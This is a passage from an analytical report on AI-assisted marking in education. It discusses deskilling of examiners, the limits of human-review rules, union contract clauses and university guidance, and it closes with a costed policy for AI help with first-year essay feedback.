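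If the time saved by AI leads to the cuts, a university can protect markers by agreeing in advance how to use that time. This doesn't work if the cuts come first, because there are no spare hours to protect. A lecturer who uses AI to do marking that was once shared between two people is unlikely to have 10 minutes for each review.

Other outcomes are only predicted, as in the scenarios Watkins invented for *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide* and gave to more than 60 colleagues at the University of Mississippi to discuss. In one, AI marking becomes common and the university raises the limit on class sizes. In another, a department stops having graduate assistants mark work, and there is talk of ending graduate teaching. In a third, a lecturer saves 10 to 15 hours a week and uses them for research, which helps the lecturer's career while a colleague who still marks by hand falls behind.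 These scenarios are useful warnings, but they are not real cases.

### How often academics hand over the grading

Lecturers can also reduce their own involvement without any decision by a manager. The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which classed 48.9% of grading-related conversations with Claude as automation, meaning that users largely handed the task over.

Among the kinds of work that Anthropic compared, only managing budgets and fundraising had a higher rate of automation, at 65%. Lecturers were much more likely to work with Claude when preparing teaching, where the rate of automation was below a quarter. The 48.9% figure covers keeping student records as well as grading. Record-keeping is more routine and less risky to hand over than judging an essay, so the rate for grading alone could be different.

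Anthropic also surveyed 22 academics at Northeastern University who had adopted AI early. They rated grading as the task AI did least well, and one said that students paid tuition for the lecturer's time, not the AI's. Many academics who use Claude for grading either disagree with this group or use it despite their doubts. Time pressure could explain why they would use it despite doubts, but neither the conversations nor the survey tested that.

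The conversations came from only about 1.5% of those linked to university email addresses, all in May and June, when many universities are marking final work. School teachers were not included. A conversation ends before the lecturer enters a mark, so someone who asked Claude to grade an essay may have read it carefully before or after. The figures show that academics often ask AI to do the whole task, but they don't show that academics stop reviewing the result. To test the fourth step properly, a university would have to record how long the same staff spend on each review over several years.

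### What teachers lose when they mark less

Ofqual's concern about expertise would apply even if AI marked perfectly. In England, many examiners are practising teachers who mark for a few weeks each summer and take what they learn back to their classrooms. They see how hundreds of students from other schools answer the same question, and discuss with senior examiners what separates one level from the next. Williamson points out that if exam boards replaced many of these examiners with AI, fewer teachers would gain this experience.

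Losing experienced examiners would also make the exam system more fragile. If the AI went wrong, an exam board would need people who could judge its marks before the fixed results deadline. Examiners take years to gain their experience, so a board that had lost most of them could not replace them in the same summer. It would then be relying heavily on the AI with few people able to tell whether the marks were right.

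Training could replace some of the lost experience, but Williamson doubts it would last. Exam boards now pay teachers to mark because they need the marks. If marking became professional development, it would have to compete for funding with everything else schools want, and could lose that funding once the initial enthusiasm had passed. The meaning of the marks could also change. Examiners maintain a shared understanding of what good history or good English looks like partly by marking together, and it is unclear who would maintain it if most of them left.

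Classroom teachers face a smaller version of the same loss. Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, accepts that AI could free time for teaching, but warns that teachers would have less of the first-hand understanding that comes from reading students' work (Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*). Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Surrey, told Times Higher Education that academics who let AI write their comments risk losing "the craft of feedback".

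All this is a forecast, as none of these sources measures a decline in teachers' skill. Exam boards in England haven't replaced their examiners, because Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker. The closest thing to a test is the Spanish experiment on the invented disease, in which people who had worked with a faulty AI kept making its mistakes when they worked without it. The forecast is still plausible because people get better at marking by doing it. It is weaker for teachers who would spend the saved time talking to students about their work, since they might learn as much that way.

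### Green's criticism of approval rules

The fifth step, in which review is still required but no longer happens, has been debated well beyond education. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in courts and welfare offices. He found that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the policies give governments a reason to use faulty or controversial tools that they might otherwise have rejected.

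In marking, this would happen if a college had doubts about an AI tool but bought it anyway because a lecturer would approve every mark, without checking that lecturers can catch the tool's errors or will have time to try. Green also argues that such rules move the blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it. If a student in the invented department complains about a wrong mark, the record will show which lecturer approved it, but not which manager allowed 7.5 minutes.

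Green's criticism applies only partly to Texas. The agency's spokesperson said its system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring", which overstates the human role, since the engine alone scores most answers. But people score at least a quarter of the answers without seeing the engine's scores, and the state compares the two sets of scores every day. The criticism would apply more easily to a platform where a teacher can approve 30 marks with one click.

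Green's evidence is consistent with review having some value. The Greek teachers corrected part of the error even when they thought the mark came from an AI, and the experienced teachers in the Chinese essay study did better with the AI than either did alone. These results suggest that human review can reduce errors, but not by enough to make a poor tool safe. An institution should therefore decide whether a tool is good enough before counting on the review, because Green's objection applies fully when the teacher is the only safeguard against a serious fault.

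### The case for less human marking

The first good argument for having AI do more of the marking is that human marking is worse than its reputation. Examiners can disagree with each other more than they disagree with the best AI. The e-Assessment Association adds that people get tired and their standards drift, which is why exam boards use double marking and statistical checks. Sherwood (2026) argues in *How many exam grades include marking errors?* that the share of GCSE and A level grades containing marking errors may be alarmingly high, and that Ofqual doesn't publish it. A lecturer who marks 120 essays in a week may skim the last 30 with or without AI. If so, it makes little sense to compare AI with a fresh, attentive expert who has 15 minutes for each essay.

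A teacher who gets back five hours could also spend them helping students who are struggling, or preparing a better lesson on what the class misunderstood. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin who dislikes much of what AI is doing to her subject, told The Austin Chronicle that she would probably rather see the state's money go to classrooms than to people reading the tests. Insisting on human marking can leave students worse off than machine marking would. The UCLA mathematicians set less homework because they had no one to mark it, and automated comments on the routine problems might have been better than no homework.

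AI can make some kinds of assessment affordable for the first time. Watkins describes a professor, Panos Ipeirotis, who wanted to know whether his students understood their own projects. He had an AI voice agent examine them orally and three AI models mark the transcripts, for about $15 in total. Ipeirotis read the transcripts and concluded that the models were less biased than he was. Of the students, 70% agreed that the exam tested what they understood, but 83% found it more stressful and only 13% preferred it. One professor's opinion of his own bias isn't strong evidence, but without AI he probably wouldn't have given an oral exam at all.

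Some marking may not need a teacher. Schools have let machines mark multiple-choice tests for decades without expecting teachers to recheck each one, and one-word answers on a vocabulary quiz aren't very different. A sensible criterion is whether reading the work would change the mark or what the teacher does next. Reading a class's first attempts at an argument would probably change both, while reading its spelling tests would rarely change either once the teacher knows which words the class got wrong.

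These arguments justify deciding openly that people will mark less of certain kinds of work, but not telling students that a lecturer reviews every essay while paying for only three quarters of the time needed. Supporters of AI marking should object to the invented department's 150-hour budget as much as sceptics do, because the department is wasting those hours on approvals if the AI is good enough to mark alone, and is 50 hours short if it isn't.

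### Whether AI faces a higher standard than people

Critics often object that nobody can see how an AI arrived at a mark. In a 2019 reply to this kind of objection, John Zerilli and colleagues accepted that deep neural networks are opaque, but argued that human decisions are not much clearer and that critics hold AI to an "unrealistically high standard". An examiner who gives an essay 62 can offer reasons, but probably can't explain why it wasn't 61 or 64, and may have thought of the reasons afterwards. Schools that accept this from a person would need some other reason to refuse it from a machine.

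Jocelyn Maclure replied in 2021 that Zerilli and colleagues were wrong to compare AI with the reasoning of a single person, because important decisions seldom depend on one person. Courts, for example, have procedures to limit the damage a biased or careless judge can do. These procedures exist because human reasoning is limited, and Maclure thinks those limits don't justify being lenient with AI. Exam boards have similar safeguards, including common mark schemes, training, hidden test scripts and appeals. On the related question of trust, Bauckham argues that students agree to sit GCSEs and A levels on the understanding that trained examiners will judge their work, so a technically perfect system could still fail if the public doesn't know how it works or who is responsible.

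Maclure has the better argument for public exams, where these checks exist, but it doesn't permanently rule out AI marking. An exam board could put an AI through many of the same checks, as Texas does when people score a random sample without seeing the engine's marks. Zerilli and colleagues' point is harder to answer for ordinary college coursework that one lecturer marks alone and no one reviews. Those students already depend on a single opaque judgement, and an AI that the college had tested on last year's essays might protect them better.

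Testing the AI, marking samples blind and hearing appeals all take staff time. In the invented department, the 100 hours that the tool really saved would easily cover this work. A blind check of 120 essays at 15 minutes each takes 30 hours, which leaves 70 hours for teaching. With the budget at 150 hours, the department is already 50 hours short for the reviews and has no time left for checks.

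## Institutional commitments that keep teachers involved

The invented department could not have cut review time from 10 minutes to 7.5 after one promising trial if its workload rules had guaranteed the full 10. Institutions can make commitments like this before they adopt AI marking, but few have gone into such detail. Loughborough University's *Universities Tell Students How to Use AI* (2025) reviews the public guidance that 16 UK universities give their staff. One university in effect kept AI out of marking or feedback, and four allowed some uses on conditions such as human review or prior approval. Eight offered principles or advice on designing assessments, without detailed rules for marking, and three were silent or ambiguous.

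### Who can enforce a commitment

A promise in a union contract protects teachers more than the same promise in a set of principles, because staff can hold the employer to it. At Miami University in Ohio, for instance, the faculty union can take a breach of its AI memorandum to arbitration. A university's own marking policy binds its staff, but the university can rewrite it and usually decides whether anyone has broken it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), written for teachers and school leaders, are non-binding, and a union's proposal doesn't bind the employer until the employer accepts it.

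Binding agreements on AI are still rare. In August 2025, only a handful of American school districts had begun to address AI in teachers' contracts (Education Week, 2025). *AI in EDU Interim survey findings on collective bargaining* (Albrechtsen and Jensen, 2026), a survey of 236 union representatives from 40 countries across the European region, found that negotiations were at an early stage.

Most existing agreements only commit unions and managers to discussing AI. *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding in Collective Bargaining Agreements Related to AI* (2026), from the National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining in Higher Education, describes agreements at five American universities, including Miami. All five send AI questions to joint committees of staff and managers. The centre warns that a union may give up bargaining rights over new technology by accepting this approach.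 Miami's arbitration clause therefore protects the union's right to discuss AI, but it doesn't guarantee staff any time for marking.

### Review time and the hours saved

The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback*, published in May 2026, requires a human subject expert to read all assessed work. It sets no minimum reading time, so a manager could allow two minutes for a 1,500-word essay and still expect the marker to read it.

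Graduate employees at the University of Oregon have asked for much more. Their union's proposal, GTFF's *Article XXX. Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), includes the line "AI use shall not be assumed when calculating GE [graduate employee] workload". For example, if an essay takes 15 minutes to mark without AI, the university would have to allow 15 minutes even if AI cut the job to 10. This fully protects the time for review but saves the university no paid hours, so an employer that wants to save money with AI is unlikely to agree. A minimum time allowance based on timed full reviews would protect enough time for review and still save the university some paid hours.

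Institutions' promises about the hours AI saves mostly protect jobs. The American Association of University Professors warned of both job losses and "work intensification" in *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), but most contract language covers only job losses. In 2026 Eastern Illinois University agreed not to lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI (American Federation of Teachers, 2026). Rowan College in New Jersey agreed not to reduce the number of union members "based solely upon the College's use of AI" (NEA, *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*).

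Clauses that rely on words like "direct" and "solely" leave a large gap. The UCLA mathematics department cut its graders for budget reasons, so such clauses would not have stopped it, even if it had then used AI to cope.

Protections can also become weaker during negotiations. In St. Paul, Minnesota, the teachers' union first proposed that the school district could not "eliminate or reduce the positions, hours or compensation" of its members because of AI. According to AFT's *Bargaining for the future*, the final contract only stops the district from eliminating staff as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting AI. The district can still leave a post empty when somebody retires. The clause also no longer mentions hours, which reviewers need most.

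The Seattle Education Association's *SEA 2026 Artificial Intelligence Proposal #1* (2026) has the most useful wording for marking. It would bar the district from treating productivity gains from AI as "a basis for staffing reductions or increased task and workload expectations", which would cover larger classes as well as job cuts. Seattle's teachers reached a deal in September that includes new guidelines on AI (FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle teachers strike avoided after contract agreement reached*), but the union's June wording may not have survived. In Australia, NTEU's *University of Melbourne staff push for four-day week and protection from AI* describes similar demands for safeguards against AI and enforceable limits on academics' workload.

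None of these clauses reserves the saved hours for teaching. A department that wants to reserve them should state how they will be used, such as for feedback meetings with students, and fix the number of paid marking hours for two or three years. If that commitment applies whatever the reason for a proposed cut, nobody has to prove that AI caused the cut.

### Approval by a named marker

Exeter also bans automatic release. An expert must "review and approve any output resulting from AI use" before students receive it. The London School of Economics approved similar rules for a pilot year, set out in *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025). Staff there may not use marks or comments that an AI produced with little or no human involvement, except for established automated marking such as multiple-choice tests. The University of Reading's *AI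 in Assessment & Feedback* is stricter about what AI can do before the review. AI must not determine marks or "generate evaluative feedback independently", though it can help staff clarify their own comments.

If each mark also carries a marker's name, a student has someone to ask about it. In July 2026, academic and professional staff at the State University of New York ratified a binding contract, in force until July 2031, under which humans have "ultimate accountability" for work done by AI systems (UUP (2026)). NCFE holds assessors "fully accountable" for their marks and feedback. Principles in Times Higher Education's *How should assessors use AI marking and feedback* call for "unwavering human accountability" from the assessor.

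The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* spread the responsibility a little more widely. Academics remain responsible for their judgements, but they need permission from a senior manager, the college's director of education, before using AI for grading. If the work counts towards the final degree, samples also go to external examiners from outside the university.

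### The moral crumple zone

Naming the marker also gives the institution someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her analysis, that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in those conditions, lost control and later received much of the blame.

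A lecturer with 7.5 minutes per essay is in a similar position, and accountability clauses on their own make this worse. NCFE, for example, doesn't require colleges to give assessors enough time for a full review. The principles in Times Higher Education also rule out challenges to academic judgement, as universities normally do. The student then can't contest the mark, and the lecturer is accountable for it without having had time to check it.

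Supporters of named responsibility can reply that students would be worse off without it, because nobody has much reason to overrule the AI if nobody answers for the mark. Lecturers also have more control than Elish's pilots, who had only a few minutes to save the plane. A lecturer can reread the essay, ask for more time or refuse to approve the mark.

This reply works for a professor with a permanent job, but it is much less convincing for an hourly-paid graduate student who has 60 essays due on Monday and may not get more work after refusing. Elish's objection is therefore a good reason to change the accountability clause, but not to drop it. The marker should be accountable for reading and judging the work, a named manager for the time allowed, and whoever bought the tool for testing it. Markers who run out of time should be able to hand essays back unapproved without penalty. Similarly,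 the GTFF proposal would let graduate employees refuse to use AI if equivalent work was possible without it, and would bar the university from disciplining them for refusing.

### Marking some work without AI

The Air France case also shows why people need practice at a job that a machine usually does. UCU, the union for UK university and college staff, insists in its *Principles for use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that employers must never use AI to "deskill academic roles", but it doesn't specify how much marking staff should do unaided. The LSE rules come closer, because they don't allow AI to replace second markers or moderators "in any capacity".

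A department could reserve 10% of essays for marking without AI. If AI saves three minutes an essay, this adds three hours to the marking of a set of 600. The benefit is uncertain, but the extra time is small. The department should choose the essays at random so that markers don't reserve the easy ones. It can then compare these essays with the AI-assisted ones to see how the tool affects marking.

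### Disclosure and appeals

LSE staff must tell students when and how they use AI in marking. Exeter expects the same, ideally well before marking begins, and suggests a form on which markers tick what the AI did, such as checking the tone or matching comments to the criteria. The form also includes a printed statement that a human has reviewed and approved all the feedback. Because the statement is the same on every form, it doesn't show that anyone reviewed a particular essay. Imperial College London has no enforceable rules on when lecturers may use AI in marking or how they must inform students, according to *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment* in its student newspaper, Felix.

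Telling students that AI is used in marking can upset them. *Get students on board with AI for marking and feedback* (Fischer, 2025) quotes one student at the University of Warwick as saying, "I would be really upset if assessors started to use AI." A university that expects this reaction has a reason to discuss its plans with students early, because they will be angrier if they find out for themselves.

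An appeal should go to someone who hasn't seen the AI's mark, because a reviewer who has seen it may anchor on the same wrong number as the first marker. NCFE requires colleges to let students complain if they believe AI has led to an unfair outcome, but the person who handles the complaint may have seen the AI's output. The LSE rules don't let students challenge academic judgement where staff have used AI-assisted feedback "appropriately". That condition leaves a little room to appeal, since students can still ask whether the marker read the essay.

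For public exams, Ian Bauckham told MPs in January 2026 that the appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker (Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026)). The person reviewing an appeal would then be the first person to judge the script. Universities have a simpler practical requirement, which is that the software must be able to produce a copy of the essay without marks, highlights or comments.

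### Contracts with suppliers

A university can't check whether it is keeping most of these commitments if the software saves only the final mark. The purchase contract should require the supplier to keep the AI's original output, the reviewer's changes, the version of the model and the time the mark was released. It should also let the university export these records after the contract ends.

NCFE requires a service-level agreement for any outside software, setting out the support the supplier must provide, but does not specifically require review logs. The European Commission recommends an agreement that covers how the supplier will deal with reported problems, and advises schools to consider how dependent on the supplier they will become. Its guidelines still give August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the new date is December 2027. A 2025 agreement at Heartland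 Community College in Illinois, quoted by the AFT, goes further on openness by requiring the college to show vendor contracts and details of data collection to a joint committee on request. The committee's remit includes grading.

Review logs can conflict with other protections for staff. GTFF, the graduate employees' union at the University of Oregon, wants to stop the university from electronically tracking how long graduate employees spend on their tasks, including through Canvas, the university's course software. The ban would also remove the easiest way to show that markers get their minimum review time. As a compromise, markers could time themselves on a small batch of essays and report only the department's average. This would show whether the time budget is realistic without identifying slow markers.

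### Consultation before adoption

Teachers who first hear about a tool after the university has bought it can do little about its logs or the time it assumes. UCU wants "consultation and agreement" through collective bargaining before an institution introduces AI, but the branches it surveyed said employers generally weren't discussing new technologies with them. In TUC's *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*, ten UK unions ask for the time and authority to choose or reject tools. Education International's *Trust cannot be automated* (2025) describes a global conference of more than 200 union leaders, educators and experts that set out to develop a shared union position on AI. These statements can influence what unions ask for but don't bind any employer.

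Agreements with employers vary widely in how much say they give staff. The St. Paul contract gives teachers a direct part in selecting, buying and assessing new tools. By contrast, Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected the union's proposed language, and it entitles Harvard to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns in a committee, and Harvard would bargain over the effects on staff only as far as the law requires.

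Only one of these agreements is reported to have changed what an institution did. The faculty contract at the Community Colleges of Spokane, in Washington state, requires both sides to "engage in discussions surrounding AI going forward". According to the NEA, staff recently decided not to turn on new AI features in their learning management system because the required discussion hadn't taken place. Without the clause, administrators could have turned the features on alone. However, they might be able to satisfy the clause with a single meeting, and the case provides little evidence about whether consultation improves marking.

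### A condition for stopping

The European Commission advises schools to introduce AI gradually and remain "open to stepping back when unintended consequences occur". It also warns that schools may be unable to give up some systems once they depend on them. The ten UK unions want educators to be able to pause or end the use of a tool when there are strong concerns. LSE limited its rules to a pilot year followed by a review, which sets a date for deciding whether to continue. None of the three specifies a result that would require an institution to stop.

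Fischer proposes a pilot that would be easy to end. Lecturers first mark the work and release the results as usual. Students can then opt in to receive extra AI comments that the lecturer has checked, but their original mark doesn't change. The pilot takes more time than ordinary marking, so it can test the quality of the comments but not whether the tool saves work.

The table gives the closest text for each commitment, its cost and what an outsider could check.

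| Commitment | Closest text and its force | Main cost | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | GTFF: proposal | Smaller time saving | Whether a timed sample of full reviews matches the budget |
| Saved hours stay with teaching | Seattle Education Association: proposal | No cut to the marking budget | Paid hours and class sizes before and after |
| No automatic release | University of Exeter: university rule | Students wait longer | Approval and release times |
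| Named person responsible | UUP: binding contract | Managers share the blame | Whether students can learn who marked the work and who set the time |
| Some marking without AI | Gordon and Walker: university rule, for second marking | Time that AI would have saved | A random list made before marking |
| Disclosure | Gordon and Walker: university rule | Some students object | Whether students can describe what the AI did |
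| Appeal to someone who hasn't seen the AI's mark | NCFE: binding on its centres, but only requires a complaints route | A full re-mark each time | Whether the reviewer received a clean copy |
| Review logs | NCFE: binding on its centres, but only requires a service agreement | Higher fees or fewer suppliers | Whether the department can export a log itself |
| Consultation | Spokane contract, reported by NEA: binding and used once | Delay and staff time | Minutes dated before the purchase |
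| Condition for stopping | European Commission: non-binding | Money held back for marking by hand | A written threshold dated before the launch |

### A policy for first-year essays

Suppose a university department has 300 first-year students, who each write two 1,500-word essays a year. Marking all 600 by hand takes 150 hours at 15 minutes each. The department wants AI to help with the comments and adopts this policy, partly modelled on one of LSE's examples:

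1. **The AI's job.** The marker reads the essay, saves a mark and writes short notes. The AI turns the notes into draft comments. It never receives the essay and never proposes a mark.
2. **Time.** Markers get 12 minutes for each essay with AI and 15 for each one without.
3. **Hours.** The budget stays at 150 paid hours for two years, with 10 more in reserve in the first year. Markers spend any hours left over on feedback meetings with first-year students.
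4. **Release.** Nothing goes to a student until the marker has checked the comments against the notes and the essay.
5. **Responsibility.** The marker answers for the mark and comments. The head of the first-year course answers for the time, and markers who run out of it can hand essays back without penalty.
6. **Practice.** Staff mark 60 randomly chosen essays without AI, 30 from each assignment.
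7. **Disclosure.** Students see a demonstration before they submit. Each AI-assisted set of comments ends with "I read your essay and chose the mark. AI helped me write up my notes."
8. **Appeals.** A student who can point to a comment that doesn't fit the essay gets a re-mark from a lecturer with a clean copy.
9. **Records.** The supplier keeps the notes, drafts, final comments and model version, and the department can export them. Nobody tracks individual markers' time.
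10. **Consultation.** Markers, including hourly-paid ones, and student representatives discuss the plan before the department signs a contract. The department must answer their objections in writing.
11. **Stopping.** After the first assignment, a colleague checks the comments on 30 AI-assisted essays and the 30 unaided ones. If at least five more of the AI-assisted essays have a false comment, the department stops using the AI. It also stops if markers' own timings average 15 minutes or more.

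With only 30 essays in each group, a difference of five could be due to chance. But the department can stop using the tool without proof that it is harmful, and it can test a better version the next year.

The costs below assume 12 re-marks, 10 minutes for each check by a colleague, and 10 hours for set-up and consultation.

| Work in the first year | Hours |
|---|---|
| 540 essays with AI | 108 |
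| 60 essays without AI | 15 |
| Colleague's check of 60 essays | 10 |
| 12 re-marks | 3 |
| Set-up and consultation | 10 |
| Total | 146 |

The department saves only four hours in the first year, and 12 in the second if set-up and consultation fall to two hours. Letting the AI propose marks would save at most another minute per essay, or nine hours, and would bring back the risk of anchoring. A department should probably not use AI for these essays just to cut costs, but it has a better reason to try if it wants fuller comments without overworking its markers.

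With the reserve, the department can stop using the tool halfway through the year. By the end of the first assignment, it will have used 83 hours on marking, checks, re-marks and set-up. Marking the second assignment by hand takes 75 hours, and another six re-marks take 1.5, bringing the total to 159.5 hours. With only the original 150 hours, the department would have to keep using a tool that had just failed its test, or ask its markers to work unpaid.
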